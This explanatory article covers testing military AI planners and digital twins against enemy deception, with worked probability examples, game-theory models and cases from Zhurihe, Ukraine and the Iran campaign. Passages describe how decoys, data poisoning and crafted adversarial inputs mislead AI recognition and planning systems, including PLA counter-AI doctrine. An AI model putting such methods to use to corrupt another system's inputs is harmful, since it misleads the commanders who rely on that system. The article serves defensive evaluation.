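# Testing military AI planners against enemy deception in digital twins and simulations

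## What AI planners, digital twins and military deception are

An AI planner is an AI system that drafts, compares or revises military courses of action for a commander. A course of action is a candidate plan for which units do what, where and when. Staff officers have long written these plans by hand, which is slow, and armed forces now want software to do part of the work. The software plans from reports about the enemy, who benefits if some of them are false. Before a commander relies on a planner, testers therefore need to learn how it performs when some of its input is deliberately false. They do much of this testing in simulation because they can't repeat a real battle.

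### From a commander's intent to a chosen course of action

Operation TigerClaw, a scenario that the US Army Research Laboratory uses for experiments, is small enough to follow all the way through. A US armoured task force stands on the west side of a river valley, and an enemy force holds the main crossings. The commander begins with an intent, a short statement of what the operation is for and how things should stand at the end of it: get across, destroy the enemy force and seize an objective on the far side called Lion. From there a US Army staff follows a set procedure, the Military Decision Making Process, which in outline runs like this:

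1. The staff analyse the mission: the terrain, the bridges, their own units, and where they believe the enemy's units are.
2. They draft several courses of action. One might mass everything at a single bridge, another might split the force between two.
3. They war-game each draft, playing it through move by move against the enemy's likely replies.
4. They compare the drafts on losses, time and risk.
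5. The commander picks one, changes it or sends the staff back to work, and the staff turn the result into orders.

An AI planner can draft, war-game or compare courses of action, or do all three, but the commander still chooses among them. Every step after mission analysis depends on the staff's picture of the enemy, so a false report that gets into that picture can affect the orders.

Press accounts of military AI often confuse planning with two related jobs, intelligence sorting and target selection. Intelligence sorting turns sensor feeds and reports into a picture of what is where. Target selection decides what to strike and with which weapon. Planning arranges one's own forces in time and space to achieve an aim. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), following the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes the sequence behind an air campaign, in which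 these jobs are fairly separate. After a commander asks for options, an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. A plans directorate then converts the database into a war plan, from which operations staff write the orders for each unit. A tool can be excellent at filling the database without ever drafting a plan, so a good score for an image-recognition model is no evidence of how well an AI planner works.

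### COA-GPT, an early planner

The same Army laboratory produced an early and well-documented planner using the TigerClaw scenario. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) used a general language model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, with a written brief and no retraining. The brief cast the model as a commander's assistant, set a template for its answers and included a few lines of Army doctrine, little more than the names of the standard forms of manoeuvre and the main offensive and defensive tasks. The model then received the mission, a description of the terrain and a list of forces. It returned a course of action that gave each of 16 friendly units exactly one order, either to move to a point and fight whatever was on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. Another version, built on a model that accepts images, also received a satellite picture with the forces drawn on it.

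The researchers scored the plans by running them in a militarised version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, with the game's siege tanks representing Abrams tanks. A plan earned ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each friendly unit lost and for each retreat back over a bridge. The researchers compared the results with those of an expert human, who played the same scenario 15 times with mouse and keyboard, and of reinforcement-learning systems, which learn by trial and error. The leading reinforcement-learning system had trained on 112,000 simulated battles, whereas COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds.

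The text-only version beat all the reinforcement-learning systems on average score without human help. After written feedback from a human, the best version came within 3.4% of the expert's mean score, but it lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this may be because each unit received only one order, at the start, while the human and the learned systems could give new orders throughout the battle.

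The result is weaker than it looks from the headline figure. Each version's 50 runs consisted of ten runs of each of five plans. The game plays out almost the same way every time, so the real sample size is closer to five than to 50. The feedback was also the same two instructions every time. The second named the unit that should hold one bridge and sent most of the other units, in two groups, against the enemy's artillery, so some of the closeness to the expert came from a human's tactics.

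For the question of deception a different feature of the set-up matters more. The researchers gave the model the type and exact position of every enemy unit. The enemy followed a script: it drove to fixed positions at three crossings and opened fire on whatever came into range, while one aircraft flew a fixed patrol. Nothing was hidden and nothing was fake, and the enemy never reacted to the plan. COA-GPT is evidence about a planner with complete and true information, and Goecks and Waytowich themselves put a more active enemy on their list of future work. (Language models have improved enormously since GPT-4 Turbo, so the scores are of historical interest. The gap in the test design would be the same with a newer model.)

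### What armed forces use in late 2026

The system with the largest public record is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It began as an attempt to get through drone video faster than human analysts could. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes a single map that shows satellite images, drone video, radar and written intelligence. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Palantir's own documentation lists computer-vision detections, target management and "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" as separate capabilities. Language models, added later, let users ask questions in ordinary English, and a former Maven technology chief told the writer of a book on the project that they also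 help analysts develop possible courses of action. That last function makes part of Maven an AI planner, though most of what the platform does is sort intelligence and select targets.

The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). These figures do not separate people who plan with Maven from people who look at its maps. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Defense One, 2026) reports that every US combatant command uses Maven for intelligence and operations data, and that the department is still working to add modelling and simulation, among other functions. Simulation is more central to other US projects, such as Thunderforge and Ender's Foundry.

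NATO has its own version of Maven. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) covered the decision by the alliance's operational headquarters to adopt it. *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), from the Joint Warfare Centre, the alliance's exercise headquarters in Norway, dates that milestone to 22 June 2026. The NATO platform can run language models from several companies, including Mistral and Meta. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that some 550 people have used it at the centre. According to the centre's commander, Maven automated the opposing force's responses in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026. This matters for testing because the same platform can help one side plan and supply the enemy's moves in an exercise.

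Agent Network is a newer US project, and the public knows much less about it. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a press release from the Department of War (until recently the Department of Defense), describes AI agents (language-model programs that carry out tasks with some independence) that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The release says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself. It promises rigorous testing but gives no results. Press coverage such as Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, emphasized targeting, and "options" in the release could mean targets as easily as courses of action. The project's progress is also unclear. The Pentagon had set a July 2026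 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, including Agent Network. In August, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department had missed the deadline and had not said where the projects stood.

Maven's reported wartime record comes mostly from Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 (U.S. Central Command, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). There is therefore little doubt that Maven was used in target selection.

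Sources disagree about what Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic, did in Maven. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, citing the *Washington Post*. The opening of the *Post*'s story, which the news site OODA Loop reproduced, attributes the targeting help to Maven as a whole, citing three unnamed people familiar with the system. According to Defense One, Claude did not recommend targets directly and worked more like an interface that helped operators use Maven's other parts. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* line that lists Claude's uses as intelligence assessments, target identification and "simulating battle scenarios".

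These accounts agree most about the use of AI to sort intelligence. The sourcing on Claude's part in target selection is thin and conflicting. The battle scenarios are the closest to planning, but the report gives no detail about them. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said that Maven can draft potential courses of action, but the department declined to give specific examples from the Iran conflict. Epic Fury therefore shows that a military will use such software at great scale and speed, but it is poor evidence of how well AI planners plan. The public accounts do not describe how the software handled Iranian decoys or other deception.

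The Pentagon has since stopped using Anthropic's products, including Claude, according to 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, an October Korean news item relaying the BBC. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI are replacing Claude. A planner that keeps its name and interface but runs on a new language model needs new tests because every AI model "fails in its own characteristic ways", as Scientific American put it in a piece on the switch. Pentagon strategy also calls for adopting leading models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time for testing.

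### Digital twins and ordinary simulations

Rehearsal means running a plan in a simulation or a digital twin before anyone carries it out. An ordinary simulation runs on the data its builders loaded into it. The TigerClaw map, for example, has four intact bridges, and it would still show all four if a flood destroyed one of the real ones. A digital twin simulates a particular real system or force and is updated with data from it, so when a real bridge falls or a tank breaks down, the twin shows the change.

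Giberna, Voos and colleagues (2025), in *On Digital Twins in Defence*, use a stricter definition from engineering. They require a twin to have a real asset, a virtual copy, and channels that carry information automatically in both directions, so that the copy can also send back commands or advice. If data flow automatically only from the asset to the copy, they call it a digital shadow, and if people move the data by hand, a digital model. Defence usage is looser, and a simulation with a good incoming feed is usually called a twin. That is reasonable for rehearsal, because the incoming feed keeps the simulation's starting position accurate.

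Many products sold as digital twins receive no automatic updates from the thing they represent. A photorealistic model of a port, loaded from a survey two years ago and not updated since, is only a digital model, and a plan that works in it has been tested against a port that may have changed. Realistic graphics don't show whether a model is current, so a buyer has to ask what data feeds the simulation, how often it arrives, and what happens when the feed stops.

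Even a genuine military twin has a limit that a factory twin does not, because a commander can put sensors only on friendly vehicles. Those sensors can stream fuel and position into the simulation, but its model of the enemy's vehicles depends on intelligence, which the enemy tries to corrupt.

Military trainers also classify simulations by how much of them is real:

- In a live simulation, real people operate real equipment, as when two units fight on a training range with lasers in place of bullets.
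- In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, as a pilot does in a flight simulator.
- In a constructive simulation, software stands in for both the equipment and the people who operate it, although a human may still give the orders.

The COA-GPT trial used a constructive simulation. Most rehearsals of whole plans do too, because a constructive simulation, unlike a live exercise, can run hundreds of times overnight. Whether a simulation is constructive does not depend on the data link, so a constructive simulation may or may not be a digital twin.

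Every simulation leaves things out. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the field. A planner that does well in StarCraft II, where radios never fail and crews never get lost, may do worse with a real battalion.

Emergent behaviour is a further difficulty when many units or machines act at once. It is group behaviour that arises from their interactions and that nobody wrote into any single agent. For example, drones that each follow a simple rule to stay near their neighbours may all pile up over one spot.

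### Deception, decoys, feints and noise

Deception is deliberate action by an enemy to make the planner or its commander believe something false. A decoy is an object or signal made to look like a real unit, such as an inflatable tank or a transmitter that imitates a headquarters. A feint is a real but secondary move meant to draw attention or forces away from the main one. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to keep German divisions waiting near Calais while the invasion went ahead in Normandy.

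A decoy produces a false report, which a better sensor may expose. A feint can mislead a planner even when every report is accurate. The battalion really is at the northern bridge and really is firing, but the planner draws the wrong conclusion about what the enemy means to do. A planner with perfect data on positions could still make this mistake.

Noise is unintentional error. It comes from fog, faulty sensors, typing mistakes and old records, and it can be as deadly as anything an enemy does. On the first day of Epic Fury, a missile struck a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 175 people. According to Defense One's account of the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, a fence had separated it from the base some time between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. The error,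 which no enemy had planted, stayed in a database for about a decade.

The difference between noise and deception matters for testing because an enemy can choose which information the planner loses. Suppose an enemy holds three crossings with six, five and four units, and a planner follows a crude rule of attacking wherever the reports show the fewest defenders. With accurate reports, one for each unit, it picks the crossing with four. Now suppose three of the 15 reports go missing at random. The strongest crossing looks weaker than both of the others only if all three missing reports come from it, which happens in just 20 of the 455 possible combinations, or about 4%. An enemy who can hide three units can remove the same number of reports, all from the strongest crossing. The reports then show three, five and four, and the planner sends the force into the strongest defence every time.

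The usual remedies for noise also work much less well against deception. Random errors tend to cancel when a system combines many observations, which is one reason filtering noisy input works in the twins that Giberna and colleagues describe. But ten photographs of a good decoy all appear to show a tank, so combining them only raises confidence in the wrong answer. An enemy can also learn how the planner makes its choices. Once he has worked out that it tends to choose the thinnest defence, he knows which reports are worth falsifying, and if the planner's rule changes, he can change the deception.

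## How deception misleads a planner

An enemy can mislead an AI planner without touching its software by putting something false in front of a sensor, which the defender's own systems then pass on to the planner. Suppose a commander has one armoured reserve to cover a long front, and the enemy can attack from the north or the south. The enemy plans to attack from the south and has parked a company of decoy tanks in the north. The decoys can move the reserve only if a sensor detects them, software or an analyst merges the detection with other reports into one picture, the planner builds courses of action on that picture, and the commander chooses one.

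### From the sensor to the commander

The sensor often works properly. A thermal camera aimed at a good decoy correctly shows a warm object the size of a tank. The error occurs when recognition software labels the object. The software compares the image with its training examples and returns a category and a score, such as "tank, 0.9". The score measures how closely the image resembles the tanks in the training data. If those data contained few decoys, a high score is little help in telling a tank from a copy. An enemy may also tamper with the training data beforehand. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, warns that recognition software trained on contaminated terrain data might misread the battlefield.

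Fusion, the merging of many reports into one picture, loses detail about the evidence behind that picture. Someone who sees a tank symbol on the map may not be able to tell whether it came from one photograph or five different kinds of sensor. Fusion also tends to count agreement between reports as confirmation, even when the reports are not independent. *Like Moths to a False Flame* (Dolan, 2025) describes how, in Russian and Chinese doctrine, listening equipment locates a command post's radio emissions, a drone flies over to confirm the target, and artillery fires. Because the intercept determines where the drone looks, a dummy post with the right radio traffic and vehicles can pass both checks. Dolan, who trains US Army intelligence staff, recommends such dummies. He adds that if defenders shoot down the drones that come to look, the enemy may take the strong defence as a sign that the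 site is valuable and fire without confirmation. The article reports no trial of the idea.

The picture that reaches the planner shows the decoys as an enemy tank company in the north. The planner might draft one plan that puts the whole reserve there, another that splits it and a third that strikes first, but all three assume the tanks are real. War-gaming the plans won't expose the mistake if the simulated adversary starts from the same false picture, because a reserve in the north does well against an attack from the north. A planner that also directs reconnaissance can make things worse by sending drones to watch the decoys, which leaves fewer to look south.

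Planning errors are also harder to trace than sensor errors. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, states that operators can in principle verify a machine's identification of a vehicle and retrain the model if it was wrong, but it treats generative AI used for planning as a different problem. Someone can eventually inspect a decoy and find that it is rubber, but it is harder to tell whether a failed plan was bad, because the cause could be a false report, poor reasoning or an enemy who changed his mind.

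The commander is supposed to catch what the software missed. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, lists reasons this may not happen, including opaque outputs, stress and compressed timelines. *AI Decision Support Systems*, an IAPS policy memo, says that a software failure can contribute to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a human keeps formal control of the decision. Part of the difficulty is that the commander has nothing to check the recommendation against if every map and summary on the screen came through the same fusion process.

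American doctrine treats the enemy commander as the target of deception. According to *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), it normally regards the enemy's sensors as a route to that commander, and it counts a deception as successful only if it leads to a particular decision. Deception can increase ambiguity, so that the enemy doesn't know what to believe, or reduce it by making the wrong answer more attractive. The first kind should lower an AI planner's confidence or make its recommendations keep changing, which the commander using it may notice. The second produces a clear, confident recommendation, so high confidence is not evidence that the planner has avoided deception.

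A false belief is easiest to plant when the victim already half holds it. *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (Michael Posey and Chase Metcalf, Small Wars Journal, 2025) describes a case from the 1991 Gulf War. The US-led coalition staged a large feint towards the Kuwaiti coast, with false radio traffic, inflatable decoys and landing rehearsals, while its main force moved west through the desert. Iraqi observers saw true signs of the real move, including fuel convoys, bridging equipment and new tent camps, but their leaders put these down to routine rotations or exercises because they expected an attack from the south. An invented example shows how strong this effect can be even with correct reasoning. If a commander is 95% sure that an attack will come from the north, and then gets one honest report that favours the south by nine to one, the commander should still be 68% sure of the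 north. A planner that starts with a strong assumption about enemy intentions will behave the same way.

### Why agreeing sensors may add almost nothing

The damage that decoys do to the fused picture can be calculated. Return to the commander with one reserve, and say that north and south are equally likely before any report comes in. A sensor reports armour in the north with probability 0.9 if the attack is coming from there and 0.1 if it is not. Because the two directions start out equal, the chance of a northern attack after a report is the probability of that report under "north", divided by the sum of its probabilities under "north" and "south":

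0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90, or 90%.

Now let the enemy use decoys. When he attacks from the south, he puts decoys in the north 70% of the time, and a decoy triggers the report with probability 0.9, just as real armour would. In the other 30% of southern attacks the sensor still gives a false alarm one time in ten. The probability of a report of northern armour during a southern attack is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the chance of a northern attack becomes

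0.9 / (0.9 + 0.66) = 0.577, or about 58%.

The sensor is exactly as good as before, and its report is now only a little better than a coin toss.

A natural response is to ask for more sensors. Suppose three sensors with the same error rates all report armour in the north, there are no decoys, and each sensor errs independently. The probability of all three reports is 0.9³ = 0.729 if the attack is in the north and 0.1³ = 0.001 if it is in the south, so the probability that the attack is in the north is 0.729 / 0.730, or 99.9%. A commander who saw that figure would send the whole reserve north.

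But one set of decoys can fool all three sensors. In a southern attack, all three then report northern armour with probability 0.7 × 0.729 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.5106. The correct figure is

0.729 / (0.729 + 0.5106) = 0.588, or about 59%.

The two extra sensors have raised the estimate by one percentage point. A planner that allows for decoys can still make a subtler mistake by multiplying as if each sensor faced a separate deception. It would use 0.66³ for the south and arrive at 72%.

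| What the planner assumes | Chance of north after one report | After three agreeing reports |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy uses no decoys | 90% | 99.9% |
| Each sensor faces a separate deception | 58% | 72% |
| One set of decoys faces all three sensors | 58% | 59% |

Adding more sensors of this kind will not help. The figure will only approach 1 / 1.7, or 58.8%, because there will still be doubt about whether the enemy has put out decoys.

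A fourth sensor would be far more informative if it responded to something the decoys lack. With the same 0.9 and 0.1 error rates, a report of armour in the north from this sensor would raise the chance of a northern attack from 59% to 93%, while no report would lower it to 14%. A planner should therefore check whether a single cause could have produced all the reports before treating them as confirming one another.

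Several indicators may come from a single plan rather than a single object. An April 2021 article in China's military newspaper, on 81.cn, describes another part of the Calais deception of 1944. The Allies flew twice as many reconnaissance aircraft over Calais as over Normandy, bombed twice as many targets there, and dropped twice the tonnage of bombs. A German analyst could have counted flights, targets and tonnage as three separate indicators of a landing at Calais, although all three came from one decision by the Allied planners.

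The 70% is the least reliable number in the example. Engineers can measure a sensor's false-alarm rate on a test range, but the enemy chooses how often to use decoys and can change that rate after the test. If he used decoys in every southern attack, a report of northern armour would leave the odds at 50%.

### A game of scouting and decoys

Kuhle (2024), in *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, uses game theory to model how often an enemy should lie. The model builds on matching pennies, a game in which two players each pick A or B. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and Player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1 could be a commander trying to catch an enemy at one of two crossings, and Player 2 the enemy trying to use the other.

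In Kuhle's version, each player prepares A or B, receives a signal about what the other is preparing, and then decides whether to go ahead or revise. Player 1's signal is correct with probability p and Player 2's with probability q, both greater than one half. If either player revises, the round starts again, so a battle takes place only when both think they are about to win.

In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, each prepares A half the time and goes ahead only on a favourable signal. Both players can be willing to fight only if one of them has misread the other. Player 1 wins the battles in which his own signal was right and Player 2's was wrong, so his chance of winning is

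p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

With p = 3/4 and q = 2/3, this comes to 60%. A naive Player 1 who forgets that the enemy also chooses when to act expects to win 75% of the time, because his signal is right that often.

If Player 1 has the initiative, meaning he can force a battle whenever he likes, Player 2 can no longer back out of bad positions. Player 1 then actually wins with probability p, or 75%.

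Decoys change this. Player 2 sends a decoy signal, which replaces Player 1's real one with probability δ. Otherwise the decoy fails and Player 1 gets the ordinary signal, without knowing which kind he has received. Player 2 also chooses ξ, the probability that the decoy signal points the wrong way. Player 1 then reads the enemy correctly with probability

δ(1 − ξ) + (1 − δ)p.

With p = 3/4 again and δ = 0.6 (a value chosen here for illustration), Player 1's signal is right only 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% of the time if Player 2 always lies (ξ = 1). A Player 1 who understood this would do the opposite of what the signal suggested and win 70% of the time. Against such an opponent, Player 2's best strategy is to lie two times in three and send a true signal otherwise. Player 1's signal is then right exactly 50% of the time, so Player 1 gains nothing by following it or by doing the opposite.

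If the decoys seldom get through (less than a third of the time for this value of p), Player 2 should always lie, and the signal then keeps some of its value.

Player 1 does worst when he has never considered decoys, because he keeps attacking whenever the signal looks good. Player 2 can deceive him every time, and he wins 30% of the battles he forces while expecting to win 75%. An alert Player 1 can limit his losses to those of a coin toss. Kuhle points out that decoys are most valuable against an opponent with the initiative, because that opponent acts on his signal and the other side cannot escape by withdrawing.

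This matters for AI planners because speed is a large part of their appeal. A commander who buys a planner to act first is trying to become the player with the initiative. If the planner treats the reports it receives as true, decoys will harm him more than they would a slower and more hesitant commander. The model is theoretical and very simple, though. It has two options and no AI system, its decoys require no resources, and both players know how reliable the signals are. It gives a reason for planners to expect deception, but it can't be used to predict how often a real enemy will attempt it.

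### The Zhurihe exercise and counter-AI warfare

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has tried something close to this in the field. In *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, a Defense One article, Singer and Graham (2025) describe a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. Blue played the enemy, a name the PLA uses because it grew out of the Red Army, according to the US Army command T2COM (2026). Blue fired on Red's artillery in waves, and the strikes seemed to succeed. When Blue's guns began to move away from the expected return fire, exercise control stopped the exercise and announced that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units.

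Red's commander then explained that Red had scattered decoy guns across the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed fire at them, and by firing, Blue revealed where its guns were. The decoys therefore drew fire away from Red's real guns and also served as a form of reconnaissance. Dolan proposes dummy command posts to achieve the same result.

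The Zhurihe exercise supports only limited conclusions. It is known from a press account, and Blue did not repeat the attack without decoys or with human analysts in place of the AI. Human gunners might have been fooled too. The account doesn't say how many decoys there were or how many shots were fired at them, and the explanation comes from the winning commander. The AI helped to select targets, so the exercise is not direct evidence about AI planners.

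The exercise fits a wider body of Chinese writing on what the PLA calls counter-AI warfare. Its newspaper, *PLA Daily*, set out the idea in May 2025 in an article that Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, attribute to Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie. The published scheme, as Singer and Graham summarise it, divides an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power:

- Operations against data feed in junk or corrupted examples and change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors.
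- Operations against algorithms use crafted inputs to exploit a model's weak points, so that it misclassifies things or wastes time on fruitless searches.
- Operations against computing power range from physical and cyber strikes on data centres to floods of electromagnetic noise that tie up scarce processors.

According to the *PLA Daily* article, attacking all three together is the most reliable method. Decoys belong mainly to the first group, which is probably the most troublesome for a planner. A planner given false data continues to produce plans that look normal, whereas the failure is obvious when its data centre loses power and it stops producing plans.

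The PLA's progress with anti-AI tactics is uncertain. Lyle Goldstein, a China specialist at Brown University, said in Defense Priorities' *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025) that the PLA had been "moving swiftly in the direction of anti-AI tactics". Singer and Graham add that a drone regiment began mixing real and fake targets in its drills in 2023, and that Chinese writers want deception scenarios in simulations so that commanders practise overruling bad advice from their own machines. Published articles and drills show intent, but they don't show that the methods work against a modern system.

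Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that reliance on AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy, and they name the United States, Russia, China and Israel among the countries adopting AI decision support. *淺談中共兵棋推演變革* (2026), an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, proposes using polluted data and decoys to deceive China's AI war-gaming and decision systems at the planning stage.

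### A fake radio call in Ukraine

The best-documented cases of deception in the current wars involve human victims. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) recounts one from a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, where Édouard Maurin served. On the night of 5 January 2025, Maurin and his colleagues did not know whether Ukrainian forces still held a trench at Kotlyne that their soldiers were due to occupy the next day. They did know that Russian forces were listening to their radio, so Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called for help.

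Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, come out of a bunker and start to search the trench. The Russians had intercepted the call and sent the two soldiers holding the position to check, so the Ukrainians learned who held it. In the fighting that followed, the Ukrainians used the same trick to pretend they held ground while they evacuated survivors elsewhere.

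This case shows the whole chain, from an intercepted signal to a decision to a movement. As at Zhurihe, the victim's reaction gave away his position. Any sensible commander or well-designed planner would check a suspicious report, as the Russians did, but that check was what the deceiver wanted to see. No AI is known to have played a part. Maurin, who has a financial interest because he has since founded a company that makes decoys, says that the effect on automated classifiers is proposed and has not been observed.

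Russia uses decoys on a much larger scale in its air attacks. It sends unarmed drones, built to resemble armed ones on radar, alongside armed drones. Maurin cites press reports that decoys made up half of the swarms and puts their price below $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A defender can lose this exchange without being fooled, because he may have to shoot at every drone even if he suspects that half are unarmed. A planner that fully recognised the deception would still have to decide how many interceptors to use.

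### Whether more sensors make deception harder

Many soldiers and analysts think deception is becoming harder. Drones, satellites and commercial imagery now cover the front almost continuously, and the former Ukrainian commander-in-chief Valery Zaluzhny has written of "absolute transparency" near the line. On this view, an enemy who can fool one camera still can't fool optical, infrared, radar and radio sensors for weeks without making a mistake.

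A January report in the Chinese military press (81.cn, 2021) supports the argument. It describes an artillery squad leader, Zhao Zhi, whose unit had invented a frame for camouflaging its guns quickly. The frame had defeated reconnaissance in an exercise and done well in every assessment since. Then the assessors added infrared imaging to the usual drone photographs, and the gun's engine showed up clearly under the net. Infrared imaging corresponds to the fourth sensor in the worked example, which responds to something the disguise left out. But the squad spent the next month experimenting, found a method that worked and passed.

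Advocates of deception reply that every new sensor is also a new channel for false information. An army that doesn't monitor enemy radio can't fall for a fake call. Ryan and Singer describe a Ukrainian attack near Lyptsi in December 2024 in which drones first dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines and played recorded Ukrainian voices to make it seem that soldiers were there. The attack then came from an unexpected direction and used only robots. US officials quoted by Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, call the information environment "much less transparent" than it used to be and say AI is likely to make it worse.

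Posey and Metcalf add that an army can see enemy movements without understanding their purpose. Before Ukraine invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, it moved units towards the border under cover of training and equipment exchanges, and spread the story that it could not attack before 2025. It also jammed Russian systems as the attack began. As with a feint, better cameras do little against this kind of deception.

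The two views conflict less than it seems. Using different kinds of sensors does make a decoy harder to build, because the enemy has to imitate heat, shape and radio traffic together and keep them consistent. It helps much less against a feint, or against an enemy who has found one cause that triggers all the sensors. Maurin also expects a false signature to work best on first exposure, before the deceived side retrains its software on confirmed examples. The number of sources therefore doesn't show how well a planner can resist deception. The 179 data sources that fed Maven at US Central Command in 2024 might provide many separate checks on a decoy, or only a few, depending on how many of them the same decoy could fool.

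## How a plan is rehearsed in a digital twin

Rehearsal can show a commander how a plan would fare when it rests on a wrong picture of the enemy, but only if the simulated enemy differs from the one on the commander's map. In the earlier example, the commander has one armoured reserve and faces a company of decoy tanks to the north. An AI planner might draft two courses of action. One sends the reserve north at once. The other keeps it in the centre, where it can reach either flank, though later than a reserve already stationed there.

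### From the current situation to a score

The rehearsal begins with the current state of forces and terrain. Friendly vehicles automatically transmit their position, fuel and damage, and drones or engineers report which bridges still stand. Data on enemy units comes from the fused intelligence picture, so the decoys enter the twin as real tanks unless someone intervenes.

An analyst or a language model then translates the plan into simulator orders. "Move the reserve north" becomes a list of vehicles, each with a route, a start time, a speed and a rule for when to shoot.

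The simulator runs the plan many times, because the result of a single run could be luck. Each run draws the chance events afresh, such as whether a drone spots a column, whether a shot hits, and which vehicles break down. If a plan succeeds 70% of the time, 95% of 200-run batches will score between about 64% and 76%, and 95% of 10,000-run batches will score between about 69% and 71%. When testers compare two plans, they can make the comparison more precise by using the same draws for both, so that both face the same weather, for example.

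Scoring reduces each run to a few measures, such as whether the line held, how many vehicles the defenders lost and how long the fight lasted. The choice of measures affects which plan scores best. The TigerClaw score included no points for speed, so tuning a planner to it would not favor faster plans.

The results then go back to the planner, which revises the plan for another round. A log is more useful for this than a score alone if it shows, for example, that the reserve arrived 40 minutes late in most of the failed runs. In a test of deception, the log has to leave out anything the commander couldn't have learned in the battle. If it includes the fact that the northern tanks were rubber, the planner will ignore them in the next round, and the second score won't measure how well it handles deception.

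WarMatrix, a US Air Force wargaming system, already includes most of these steps. According to the Air Force's *WarMatrix* briefing, the first version holds data on 22,000 platforms, accepts a commander's intent in ordinary language and checks whether the resulting moves are physically feasible. AFSIM, a military simulation framework, generates the outcomes, and the system logs events so that users can trace them. The roadmap lists automatic drafting of courses of action as further development.

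### What the twin has to model

For a plan like the reserve's, the twin needs at least five things:

- **Movement.** Tanks queue at bridges, bog down in mud and get lost at night. A reserve that always arrives on time makes the plan to wait in the centre look better than it is.
- **Sensing.** Each sensor needs its own rules for what it detects and what it mistakes for something else. If the simulated thermal camera always recognises a decoy, the test contains no deception.
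- **Communications.** Reports and orders take time, and some never arrive. A warning from the south that reaches headquarters an hour late may be no use.
- **Supply.** A reserve that drives north after decoys and then turns back has burned fuel that it may need in the south.
- **Beliefs.** The twin needs a record of what each side thinks is true, including what it thinks the other side intends.

Builders have the most practice with the physical items. Beliefs are harder, and a test of deception depends on them.

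### True state and believed state

A simulation that keeps only one record of the battlefield can't represent a decoy. Suppose the attacker places a company of rubber tanks in the north. If the record lists them as real tanks, the simulator will let them drive and shoot, and if it leaves them out, no sensor will detect them. The simulator therefore needs a true record, in which the tanks are rubber, and a separate record of what the defender believes, in which they are real. It also needs a third record for the attacker, who doesn't know whether the decoys have fooled the defender.

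Each part of the simulation should then use only the record it would have in a real battle. Simulated sensors read the true record, with errors, and write reports into the defender's record, which is the only one the planner reads. Vehicles move, shoot and run out of fuel in the true record, which the scoring software also reads. If the defender shells the decoys, he loses ammunition in the true record, while his own map shows a destroyed tank company. The attacker learns that the reserve has gone north only if one of his own sensors detects the move. Without a separate record for the attacker, a simulation could not reproduce what Red learned at Zhurihe when Blue fired.

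In a feint, the two records can agree on every position and differ only on the attacker's purpose, so a simulator that stores only positions can't show that the defender is wrong.

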